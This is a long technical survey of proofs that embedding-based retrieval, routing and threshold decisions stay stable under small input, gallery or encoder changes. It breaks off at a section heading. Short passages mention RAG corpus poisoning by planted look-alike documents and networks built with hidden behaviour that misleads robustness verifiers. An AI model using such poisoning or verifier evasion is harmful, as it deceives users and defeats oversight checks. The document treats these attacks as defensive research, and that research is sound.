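# Certifying that embedding-based AI decisions are robust to small input changes

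## Embedding-based decisions and what a certificate says about them

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a machine-learning model assigns to an input such as a sentence or a photograph. The model, called an encoder, has learned from data to place similar inputs close together, so a program can compare two inputs by measuring the distance between their embeddings. Image search, face recognition and the retrieval stage of many chatbots work this way. These systems compare an incoming input, called the query, with a set of stored items, called the gallery.

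A certificate is a mathematical proof that an embedding-based system's decision stays the same for every change within a stated set. Researchers want these proofs because a change too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, point out that image search has this weakness because its encoder does. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes a similar problem in text, where a similarity of 0.84 between a question and a document means little if a paraphrase of the question scores 0.71.

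### Three decision rules

An employee might write "I can't log in since I got a new phone" to a company's automated help desk, perhaps with a screenshot attached. The encoder turns the request into a vector.

The desk first looks for a help article. It measures the distance from the request's vector to the vector of every article in the gallery and picks the article whose vector is closest. Wu and colleagues study this nearest-item rule on photographs of products.

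Next, the desk routes the request to the team with the highest score. Each team (accounts, hardware, billing) has a stored vector, and its score is typically the dot product of that vector and the request's vector, computed by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) treats the same rule for images, with a fixed list of candidate captions in place of the teams.

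Finally, a language model drafts an answer from the article, but the desk sends the draft without human review only if the article's score is above a threshold, say 0.8. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) deals with this kind of decision for perceptual hashes, compact fingerprints for recognising copies of an image. The system decides whether an image matches a registered reference image.

If all vectors have length one, the nearest item is also the item with the highest dot product. Otherwise, a long vector can have the highest dot product without being the nearest. The threshold rule differs more from these two because it does not compare items with each other. The right article can still score far above all the others when its score drops from 0.81 to 0.79, below the threshold, and the request goes to a person.

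### Every change, or every change somebody tried

Write D(x) for the decision on a query x, and S(x) for the set of changed versions of x that matter, the perturbation set. A certificate is a proof of this statement:

*for every x′ in S(x), D(x′) = D(x).*

Often S(x) is a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance r of x, and r is then the certified radius.

Researchers also differ on what counts as "the same decision". Wu and colleagues certify that the nearest photograph still belongs to the same class of product, though the photograph itself may change. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, prove that the set of the k best items stays the same, though their order may change. For the help desk, a guarantee of "some article about logging in" is weaker than a guarantee of "this article", and a buyer should check which one the certificate provides.

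A test checks the decision for each x′ on a list, rather than for every x′. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) is a careful example that tests a family of models that embed texts and images in one space. It reports how far a perturbed query moves in embedding space and how much the list of top results changes, and it flags cases where a tiny move reshuffles the list. One such case proves that a decision is fragile, but finding none doesn't prove that it is robust, however many inputs are tested. Suppose the help desk tries 1,000 random rewordings and none of them changes the routing. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of rewordings of that kind would change it. This is good news about ordinary users, but it is very little evidence about an attacker, who doesn't reword at random.

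A test is also a proof in one case, when the perturbation set is finite and small enough for the test to check every member. For a similar reason, Koomullil defines certificates for text over finite, declared families of changes, so that the claim covers only that family.

### Sound, complete, deterministic, probabilistic

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe a verifier as an algorithm that takes an input and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the claim holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the claim holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues note that a search for counterexamples is also complete if it returns "true" when it finds none. Such a search,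 like the earlier test of 1,000 rewordings, is not sound.

A certificate should be accepted only if the method behind it is sound, and a method that is sound on paper can become unsound when implemented in code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a tiny network with two outputs, *tiny·x* and *−tiny·x*, whose decision flips as x passes zero. An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues rounded this network's sensitivity down to 0. A sensitivity of 0 means that no input change can move the output, so the certifier would have approved any radius. The correct bound was about 7 × 10⁻¹², which is small but enough for the decision to flip.

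Complete verification takes too much computation for most uses. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that it is NP-complete for neural networks, and no known algorithm for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows. Most practical methods therefore compute a cautious estimate and issue no certificate when the estimate isn't good enough.

A refusal to certify can therefore mean either that the decision really can change within the set or that the method was too loose to prove that it can't. Experiments by Wu and colleagues show this looseness. Their method averages embeddings over random noisy copies of the query. With 10,000 copies, it rejected 14% of the queries that appeared to be correctly retrieved, because the sampling error was too large relative to their lead. With 100,000 copies, it rejected about 4%, because the estimate was more precise,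 even though the decisions themselves were no more stable.

A change that moves an embedding by more than the decision margin (the gap between the winner and its closest rival) may still leave the decision unchanged. Koomullil imagines a synonym that moves a query's embedding by 0.35 when the margin is 0.10, and concludes that the ranking has silently changed. But the vector could have moved away from every rival, which would leave the ranking intact. Showing that a decision is fragile requires finding a change that flips it. Li and colleagues describe attacks and certificates as bounding the true radius from opposite sides. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.5 and a certificate holds at 0.1, the radius lies between those values, but its exact value is unknown. A system that cannot certify a request can still abstain by passing it to a person or a fallback.

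Certificates also differ in whether issuing them involves chance. If a harmful change exists, a deterministic method always refuses to issue a certificate, while a probabilistic method refuses with probability at least 1 − α. The randomness comes from the method's own sampling, and α is a small number fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.01. For a help desk that seeks certificates for 10,000 requests a day, this allows up to 100 false certificates a day on average in the worst case. A smaller α would lower that number, and in their experiments the results barely changed when they varied α.

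### Four things that can change

So far "a change" has mostly meant a change to the query. A deployed system has four parts that can change, and a proof about one doesn't cover the others.

The **raw input** is the text or the pixels. Users and attackers control it, so this is the change that people usually care about.

The **query embedding** is the vector the encoder produces. Proofs at this level are easier because they involve only points and distances. But the help desk can't tell from a ball in embedding space which sentences have embeddings inside it.

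The **gallery** changes whenever somebody publishes, edits or deletes an article. A proof about rewordings no longer applies once a new article is closer to the request than the old winner was, and an attacker may deliberately publish such an article. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this attack in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from retrieved documents. The attacker cannot change the query or the retriever but can still push legitimate evidence out of the results by planting a document that resembles the query.

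Certificates also exist for gallery changes. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) holds the query fixed and lets an attacker corrupt a limited number of the retrieved passages. It forms many small combinations of passages and selects one that lies close to the majority of the others, so combinations without poisoned passages must outnumber the rest. For example, ten passages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21, less than a majority, if three are. When clean combinations are the majority, the guarantee limits how far the combined embedding can shift, but it does not establish that the language model will still give the same answer.

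An **encoder** can produce different embeddings for the same input after its owner retrains it, or when only the hardware or number format changes. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a run with the same software and settings on a different model of graphics processor. Every set of embeddings differed, and so did the retrieved passages and prompts for 126 of 776 items. Some of these differences may come from text recognition, which also gave different output for 10 of 43 scanned documents. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that embeddings were perfectly repeatable within one configuration but differed slightly when the number format changed.

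The cause is rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, which can make a result depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They argue that existing verifiers prove claims about an idealised network with exact real numbers, which is a different mathematical object from the network on the server. To show this, they built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only under a particular order or precision of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. An honest operator faces less risk than this, because small drift only matters for decisions with a small margin. Even so, "the encoder" in a certificate has to include the machine it runs on.

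Whoever issues a certificate should therefore state which part varies, over what set, and which versions of the other parts stay fixed. *Double Down on Defense* does this by fixing the registered reference and letting the attacker modify only the query submitted later. For the help desk, a usable certificate might read: "With encoder version 4 in 32-bit arithmetic on the production servers, and the team vectors of 1 October, every text that differs from this request by at most two swaps from the attached synonym list goes to the accounts team." The wording is clumsy, but if any clause were removed, nobody could tell when the guarantee stops applying.

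### A stable decision can be wrong

Suppose the encoder breaks and maps every request to the same point, while the team vectors stay the same. Every request now goes to one team, say billing. No rewording can change this, so every request gets a certificate with an unlimited radius, even though the help desk is useless. Wang and Wu warn alongside their own stability theorem that "a systematically biased encoder is perfectly stable".

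Only a constant decision is stable everywhere, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove for classifiers on real-valued inputs in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must flip somewhere, and at that point no radius, however small, is safe. In their toy classifier with a single numerical input, the label flips at about 0.6946, so an input of 0.7 has a safe radius of about 0.0054 and an input at the flip has none. The proof rules out a guarantee of stability at every possible input, which is how they read the term "certifiably robust". It does not rule out a certificate for one particular request, provided that the system may abstain near the borders, so their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile goes too far.

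The perturbation set can itself cause errors if it contains changes that should alter the decision. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was certified on 87% of test images against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit, trying to make people read a different digit. The model's label matched the human readers' label on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were still valid, because they guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even when a 3 had been turned into a 5. Similarly, "Cancel my account" and "don't cancel my account" differ by one word, and a help desk certificate that covers both would guarantee the same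 decision for opposite requests.

Koomullil separates computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is right about the world. Certificates for embedding-based decisions provide only computational verification. Wu and colleagues restrict their certificates to queries whose nearest item has the correct label, which they can check because their benchmarks are labeled. A help desk searching for the right article does not know the correct answer in advance, so it cannot apply the same restriction.

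### Two bounds, joined

Most of these proofs combine two bounds. The first is on how far the query's embedding can move before the decision changes, given the geometry of the gallery. This distance depends on the margin. The second is on how far the encoder can move the embedding when the input changes by a given amount. This is often expressed using the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

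Dividing the embedding's permitted movement by the encoder's stretch factor gives a certified radius for the raw input. If the embedding of the employee's screenshot may safely move by 0.06, and the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, then every altered screenshot within a distance of 0.02 gets the same decision. Wu and colleagues use this method for the nearest-item rule. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) uses it for scores above a threshold, and shows that the same reasoning covers small changes to the stored objects. *Double Down on Defense* instead derives a radius for the image directly from the probability of a match under random noise, without a separate bound on the embedding.

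The permitted movement is much easier to bound than the stretch factor, because it follows from stored vectors that the operator can look up. The stretch factor must cover everything a large neural network might do to an input, and ordinary networks come with no useful value for it. Wu and colleagues therefore certify a noise-averaged version of their encoder and guarantee nothing about the original.

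## How far an embedding can move before the decision changes

The help desk has embedded a request as the vector q and selected the article with vector a. Every other article in the gallery is a rival. The first of the two bounds is how far q can move, in any direction, before some rival beats a. We can calculate it exactly with geometry, using only q and the stored vectors.

### One half-space for each rival

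Under the highest-score rule, a beats a rival b when q · a > q · b. Moving everything to one side gives

*q · (a − b) > 0.*

The vectors q that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in the hundreds of dimensions that encoders typically use.

Under the nearest-item rule, a beats b when ‖q − a‖² < ‖q − b‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The squared length of q appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

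*2q · (a − b) > ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².*

This is also a half-space, with its boundary halfway between a and b. If a and b have the same length, the right-hand side is zero and the two rules have the same boundary.

Article a wins only if it beats every rival, so its decision cell is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each rival. Any such intersection is convex, so the straight line between any two points in the cell stays inside it. Under the nearest-item rule, the decision cells are the Voronoi cells of the gallery. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on product search, describes the same partition for unit-length vectors and the highest dot product, in which each document has one convex cell on the sphere and a query retrieves the right document only if it lands in that document's cell. When the stored vectors have unequal lengths, the highest-score rule can leave an item with no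 cell, because for every query some other item scores higher.

### The exact radius

Moving q by a step δ changes the score difference between a and b by δ · (a − b). This is at most the length of δ times ‖a − b‖, and it reaches that size when the step runs parallel to the line from a to b. The distance from q to the boundary with b is therefore

*r(b) = (q · a − q · b) / ‖a − b‖,*

the score of a minus the score of b, divided by the distance between the two items. For the nearest-item rule the same reasoning gives

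*r(b) = (‖q − b‖² − ‖q − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).*

The certified radius is the smallest r(b) over all rivals b. It is exact because no rival can beat a within that distance, but a slightly longer step in the worst direction puts at least one rival ahead.

Suppose q = (1, 0), a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The scores of a and b are 0.8 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. The distance between a and b is about 0.28, so q can move about 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71, before the decision changes. A sketch confirms this, since the boundary is the diagonal through the origin and its closest point to q is (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 away.

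A third article, c = (0.28, −0.96), has a score of 0.28. This is far below b's score, yet c's boundary is much closer to q. The scores of a and c differ by 0.52 and the distance between the two articles is about 1.64, so r(c) is about 0.32. Because b lies right beside a, a move that lowers a's score lowers b's almost as much. Article c lies on the other side of q, so a move towards c lowers a's score while raising c's.

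The program therefore can't compute an exact radius from the runner-up by score alone, but it doesn't have to check the whole gallery. Two unit-length vectors are at most 2 apart, so the distance to a rival's boundary is at least half the rival's score gap. Once the program has found a boundary at 0.32, it can skip every article that scores more than 0.64 below a. It needs a complete list of the remaining articles, and a fast approximate search index may leave some out.

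In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of neural networks to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and checked which item became the new winner when a decision changed. In image classification, it was the old runner-up in 82% of the changed decisions. In image retrieval, it was the old runner-up in 40%, and the other new winners came from further down the list.

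### What the half-margin rule loses

Many certificates use a simpler rule, which needs only the winner and the runner-up. Suppose q moves to q′, at most r away. By the triangle inequality,

*‖q′ − a‖ ≤ ‖q − a‖ + r and ‖q′ − b‖ ≥ ‖q − b‖ − r.*

So a remains nearer than b as long as r is less than half the distance margin, ‖q − b‖ − ‖q − a‖. In the example, the two distances are about 0.63 and 0.89, so the margin is 0.26 and the safe radius is 0.13, less than a fifth of the true distance to that boundary.

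The loss has a simple formula. Because ‖q − b‖² − ‖q − a‖² is a difference of squares, the exact distance equals

*half the margin × (‖q − a‖ + ‖q − b‖) / ‖a − b‖.*

The fraction is never below 1, again by the triangle inequality, and it equals 1 only if q lies on the line segment between a and b. In the example it is about 5.4. The half-margin proof allows for a step that moves q directly away from a and directly towards b. No such step exists when a and b lie in nearly the same direction from q, which is common in a gallery with many similar articles.

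Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove that the hyperplane bound is never worse than half the margin and takes the same order of computation. There is therefore little reason to use half the margin with ordinary straight-line distance. It is useful for other distances, because its proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, even where there are no hyperplanes to measure. Voráček and Hein use it with a perceptual distance between images, computed from the internal layers of a neural network.

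A version based on scores is also common. If the stored items have length one, moving q by r changes each score by at most r. The winner's score might drop by r while a rival's rises by r, so the decision cannot change if r is less than half the score gap, which is 0.10 in the example. This bound is the exact formula with ‖a − b‖ replaced by its largest possible value, 2, so it is exact only for items that point in opposite directions.

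Zhou and colleagues prove that the score rule cannot be improved if every score may change independently by up to ε, because whenever the gap is smaller than 2ε, some allowed change swaps the two items. The radius above can be larger because moving the query cannot change the scores independently. In the example, a step of 0.10 can change either score by up to 0.10, but it changes the difference between them by at most 0.028.

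Whether a check uses individual scores or score differences matters a great deal in practice. Zhou and colleagues built a check that accepts a rounded model's top result when its lead exceeds a threshold, which they set by comparing the rounded and original models on sample queries. They allowed at most 10% of all queries to be accepted with a top result that differed from the original model's. With a threshold based on the largest change in any single score, the check accepted no retrieval queries. With one based on changes in score differences, it accepted 11% of text queries. Their guarantee is statistical and assumes that future queries resemble the sample, so it is weaker than a certificate for one request, but using score differences helps for the same geometric reason in both cases.

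### Cosine similarity and thresholds

Many encoders scale every embedding to length one. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them, and only the direction of q matters. For a unit-length query, r(b) is the sine of the angle between q and the boundary. In the example with a and b, a lies 37 degrees from q and b lies 53 degrees from q. The boundary is halfway between them, at 45 degrees, which gives the exact radius of 0.71.

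*Feature-Space Smoothing* states the same condition as a limit on cosine similarity. Article a keeps its lead over b as long as the cosine between the old and the new query embedding is above

*√(1 − (q · a − q · b)² / (2(1 − a · b))).*

For unit-length items, the denominator is ‖a − b‖², so this expression equals √(1 − r(b)²). The required cosine for the whole decision is the largest of these values over all rivals, because the nearest boundary is the strictest.

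Requiring the moved embedding to have length one also makes the safe distance slightly larger. The closest boundary point, (0.5, 0.5), is shorter than that, so it isn't a valid embedding. The closest valid boundary point is at 45 degrees on the unit circle, about 0.77 from q instead of 0.71. Voráček and Hein similarly enlarge the safe distance by ruling out images with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.

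A threshold is simpler, because it involves a single half-space. If q · a has to stay above t, the safe distance is (q · a − t) / ‖a‖. For a unit-length article, this is the score minus the threshold. This margin isn't halved, because the threshold stays fixed while the score moves. In the earlier example, a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.8 gives a safe distance of 0.01, or about one degree of rotation. If the desk wants both the same article and a score above the threshold, the certified radius is the smaller of the two radii. A decision that no article matches well enough requires every article to stay below the threshold, so the article closest to the threshold sets the radius.

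### The top k as a set and as a list

A retrieval system that passes five articles to a language model needs a certificate that covers all five. The top-k set stays the same if every selected item still ranks above every unselected one. Each such pair defines a half-space, and the exact radius is the distance to the nearest boundary. The resulting regions form an order-k Voronoi diagram. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) points out that the number of regions equals the number of different top-k sets the gallery can produce, which is hard to bound tightly.

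The simple rule also applies to a set of the top k items. Wang and Wu prove that the set stays the same if no score changes by more than ε and the kth score leads the next one by more than 2ε. When items have different error bounds, a smaller gap can be enough. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026), which compresses stored documents, requires only that the gap exceed the largest error bound among the selected items plus the largest among the rest. With bounds of 0.01 inside the set and 0.03 outside it, the gap must be above 0.04, whereas a single bound of 0.03 for every item would require a gap above 0.06.

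Keeping the order as well requires a large enough gap between each pair of neighbours in the list. Suppose the scores are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.70. The same three items stay in the top three if each score changes by less than 0.09, but their order is guaranteed only if each score changes by less than 0.005.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* uses "top five" in a weaker sense, counting a retrieval as correct if a right caption stays among the top five. This is easier to certify than keeping the caption first. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves a bound that applies to this criterion. It defines a margin as the score of the best relevant item minus the score of the kth-best irrelevant one, and shows that for unit vectors this margin changes by at most twice the distance the query moves. As long as the margin stays positive, at least one relevant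 item remains in the top k.

Keeping exactly the same top five items is usually much harder than keeping the same top item. Zhou and colleagues found that the gaps below first place were about ten times too small for the top-k rule to be usable. Even in classifiers that stayed accurate after the rounding, the top-five set stayed the same for only 28–47% of inputs.

A change in the selected set may do little harm. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) proves that if no score moves by more than η, the new set's total score, measured with the original scores, is lower by at most 2η for each item swapped. If η is 0.01 and two of five articles are swapped, the total falls by at most 0.04, so the replacements originally scored nearly as high as the articles they replaced.

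### When the gallery moves too

All the radii so far are for stored vectors that stay fixed. If the operator re-embeds the gallery in a different number format, the article vectors move as well as the query vector.

If q, a and b can each move by r, the distance between q and a can change by up to 2r, and the distance between q and b can change by up to 2r in the opposite direction. The margin can therefore shrink by up to 4r, so the safe movement falls from half the margin to a quarter of it.

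*Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, September 2026) proves this for nearest-neighbour graphs, which link every point to its k nearest others, so each point is both a query and a gallery item. If a point's (k+1)th neighbour is farther away than its kth by γ, all points can move by less than γ/4 without changing which neighbours that point links to.

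Sumiya also shows that no number below four works in general. For example, a query at 0 on a line, with its nearest item at −1 and the rival at 1.4, has a margin of 0.4. If the query moves to 0.1, the nearest item to −1.1 and the rival to 1.3, each a shift of 0.1, both items are 1.2 away from the query. Any further movement in the same directions makes the rival closer.

The factor depends on what can move. Sumiya gives a refined version for points that drift at different speeds, and the same argument works for separate limits on distance. If the query moves by at most r(q) and the two items by at most r(a) and r(b), the order is safe as long as

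*2r(q) + r(a) + r(b)*

is below the margin. With a fixed gallery the last two terms vanish and the factor two returns. The query's limit counts twice because the query is an endpoint of both distances.

For the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the quarter rule gives a radius of about 0.065. The exact radius under the nearest-item rule is about 0.12 if all three vectors can move freely by the same amount, compared with 0.71 if the items are fixed. Most of the larger radius depends on a and b keeping the same position relative to each other, so a certificate that uses it has to guarantee that they do.

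The quarter rule works better for small numerical drift than for a retrained encoder. Retraining might rotate the whole embedding space, which would move every vector a long way but leave the distances between vectors unchanged. A bound based on how far each vector moved would then fail to certify any decision, even though none had changed.

Certifying every query at once makes the radius very small. Sumiya applied the theorem to 585 particles from a simulated fluid flow at three moments, with five neighbours each, giving 1,755 neighbour sets. The smallest margin was about 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, which set the radius for every set at about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. Sumiya notes that the true safe radius for this configuration may be larger, because the theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement.

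### Near-ties and answers with several items

As a query approaches a boundary, its certified radius shrinks to zero, as it did in the toy classifier of Izza and Marques-Silva.

But a small score gap doesn't always mean a small radius. Two almost identical articles might have vectors 0.004 apart and scores that differ by 0.002. The radius is then 0.5, because moving the query changes both scores by nearly the same amount. Rounding the stored vectors could still swap the articles' order, because it can change each score separately.

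When two articles are unrelated and their scores are close, a small movement of the embedding can change the decision. Two perpendicular unit vectors are about 1.41 apart, so a score gap of 0.01 leaves a radius of 0.007. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) argues that such gaps shrink as the number of dimensions grows, because the vectors become nearly perpendicular and all cosine scores crowd around zero. This describes random directions well, but encoders are trained to place related items close together, so measurements are a better guide to how common near-ties are.

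Zhou and colleagues divided the gap between each input's top two scores by twice the largest score change that 4-bit rounding caused. A result of at least 1 guarantees that rounding leaves the winner unchanged. The median was 5.73 for classification and 0.081 for retrieval. They attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to separate the correct class from every other class, while a retrieval model learns to separate a matching document only from the sample of non-matching ones it saw alongside it, so training does not push the best document away from the second best.

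*Feature-Space Smoothing* found a similar contrast when certifying robustness to changes in an image's pixels. With the same encoder, SigLIP 2, and the same noise setting, it certified the correct class for 85.6% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.25, but the correct caption for only 10.5% of COCO photographs. The classification task had just 50 classes, and many of the captions resembled one another.

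If the desk abstained on every near-tie, it would pass most of its searches to a person. It could instead return several articles when the order is unclear. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule, called the inflated top-k. The rule includes an item if the actual list of scores is within Euclidean distance ε of another list in which that item is in the top k and leads the (k+1)th score by at least ε/√2.

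For two articles and k = 1, the inflated rule returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2, or about 0.035 if ε is 0.05. Scores of 0.84 and 0.80 give only the first article. If they drift to 0.81 and 0.83, ordinary top-1 selection switches to the second article, but the inflated rule returns both, so the first is still in the answer. Liang and colleagues prove that when two score lists are less than ε apart, the inflated rule's answers share at least k items.

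They also prove that whenever this rule returns more than k items, so must any other rule that has the same guarantee, always includes the ordinary top k, and treats all items alike. The rule is also easy to compute, since the first k − 1 items always stay and only the last place needs extra candidates.

The guarantee is limited for retrieval because it requires two answers to overlap but not to be identical, so a later step that picks one article from the set can bring the instability back. The required ε can also become very large, because it covers the whole list of scores. If 10,000 scores each change by 0.01, the list has moved by 1.0. With ε set to 1.0, the rule would return a large part of the gallery, so it is better suited to a shortlist.

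A cruder option avoids the second problem. If no single score can change by more than ε, the desk can return every article within 2ε of the top score, which includes every possible winner. If an attacker has already altered the request, the set computed from the altered version still includes the article that the original request would have received. The drawback is that the list can be long. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with an image model rounded to 4 bits, every retrieval query had at least one other candidate within 2ε of the winner, compared with about a quarter of classification inputs.

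### The same class instead of the same item

If a certificate only guarantees that the result stays in the same class, such as "some article about logging in", then switching between articles in that class doesn't count as a change. The true radius for the class is therefore at least as large as the true radius for the specific article.

The three articles from earlier could fall into two classes, with a and c about logging in and b about billing. The certificate for article a has a radius of 0.32, because beyond that distance c could rank above a. Switching from a to c doesn't change the class, so the certificate for the class has a larger radius of 0.71, beyond which b could rank first.

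The region for a class is a union of convex cells, which need not itself be convex. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, show how to measure the exact distance to the region's edge. For each item j of another class, they find the shortest step that brings the query closer to j than to every item of the original class. Finding this step is a convex quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The length of the shortest step over all j is the exact radius.

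They also give a bound that requires no optimisation. For j to win, the query must cross the boundary between j and each item of the original class. The distance to the farthest of these boundaries is therefore a lower bound on how far the query must move for j to win, and the smallest such bound over all j is a certified radius.

Wang and colleagues computed both the exact radius and the quick bound for 100 images of handwritten digits, using raw pixels as the vectors. The exact radius averaged 1.491, and the quick bound averaged 1.370, about 92% of the exact value. Each image had about 54,000 candidate quadratic programs, but by sorting them and discarding those that could not affect the result, they had to solve only 2.5 on average. An older method, which moved each image straight towards a nearby image of another class, changed the label at an average distance of 1.851. This overestimates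 the true radius by about a quarter, because the shortest path out of a region rarely leads straight towards another item.

The problem is harder when several neighbours vote on the label. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) explains that the number of cells to check grows exponentially with the number of voters, which makes the exact method impractical. Wang and colleagues extend their quick bound to this case without extra computation, but it locates the radius less precisely. When they distinguished the digits 0 and 8, they could place the average radius between 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, but only between 2.18 and 3.79 with nine.

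A class certificate also depends on the labels. If someone files a billing article under "logging in", a switch to that article counts as acceptable, so the certificate doesn't rule it out. Even correct labels may be too broad. "Reset your password" and "move your login codes to a new phone" could both belong to "logging in", but only the second helps the employee with the new phone.

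## Bounding how far an input change can move the embedding

The second bound limits how far the encoder f can move an embedding when the input changes. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

*‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.*

Any larger number is also safe. Dividing an embedding radius by L gives the input radius, as with the employee's screenshot earlier. This method uses no random sampling, and once L is known, each certificate needs only one run of the encoder.

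The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for classifiers, in which the certified radius is the winning class's lead in score divided by √2 · L. A classifier's score for a class is the dot product of its output with a vector that has a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The vectors for any two classes are √2 apart, so the rule is the exact half-space distance divided by L.

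### Why multiplying layer bounds fails

An encoder is a chain of layers, and its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which a program can compute. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. An upper bound for a network of such layers is therefore easy to get.

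The product of the layers' factors is usually far too large. Twelve layers with a factor of 2 each give 2¹² = 4,096, so an embedding radius of 0.2 becomes an input radius of about 0.00005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, the smallest possible change to one value is about 0.004, so the certificate covers only the original screenshot.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a pessimistic bound because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged. Six such pairs would give a bound of 4,096 when the true constant is 1.

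Computing the constant more accurately would not help most ordinary networks, because their true constants are also large. Brau and colleagues plot the winning class's lead around one small photograph for ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. The lead is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero about 0.07 away, so no valid certified radius for that photograph can exceed about 0.07, and the network's constant must be at least about 100. A network built to have a constant of 1 gets a certified radius of about 0.24, even though its lead is only about 0.34.

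### Layers with a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever its depth. The usual building block for such layers is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Ordinary training doesn't keep matrices orthogonal, so researchers have to enforce orthogonality.

One option is to add a penalty to the training objective that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. Brau and colleagues point out that this brings the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly guarantee orthogonality. Another option is to compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. For example, a program can take any square matrix, subtract its transpose and apply the matrix exponential. For a two-by-two matrix, the result is a rotation, and training changes only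 the angle. With most such formulas, the operator can store the matrices after training, so the encoder runs as fast as an ordinary one.

A third option starts with orthogonal matrices and takes each training step within the set of orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used it in *LipNeXt* to train image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. They prove that a convolution, the operation that combines neighbouring pixels in most image networks, preserves distances on a single channel with wrap-around edges only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some features by one position and mixes features with orthogonal matrices, using neither convolution nor attention.

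On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues report up to 8% more images correctly classified and certified at radius 1 than with earlier Lipschitz models. A radius of 1 is still small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows an attacker to change every value by about 0.0026, less than one step on the 256-level colour scale, or to change a single value from its minimum to its maximum.

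The number of parameters is therefore no longer the main obstacle for images. But an operator can't apply these methods to an encoder someone else has already trained. A constant of 1 is also not enough by itself, because a network that shrinks all its outputs to almost nothing satisfies the limit but has useless margins. Training has to enlarge the margins as well, typically by penalising every example whose lead is too small for the desired radius. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is harder for a retrieval encoder than for a classifier.

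Encoders raise two further problems. First, many of them finish by scaling the output to length one, which can increase distances. Two outputs of length 0.1 that are 0.01 apart can end up about 0.1 apart. For the highest-score rule, the desk can avoid this by computing the radius from the unscaled output, because scaling the query multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. This doesn't work for a threshold on cosine similarity. Second, Brau and colleagues report proofs that some networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every function with that constant, but only for functions that output a single number. The question is open for functions that output vectors, as encoders do.

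### Attention has no global constant

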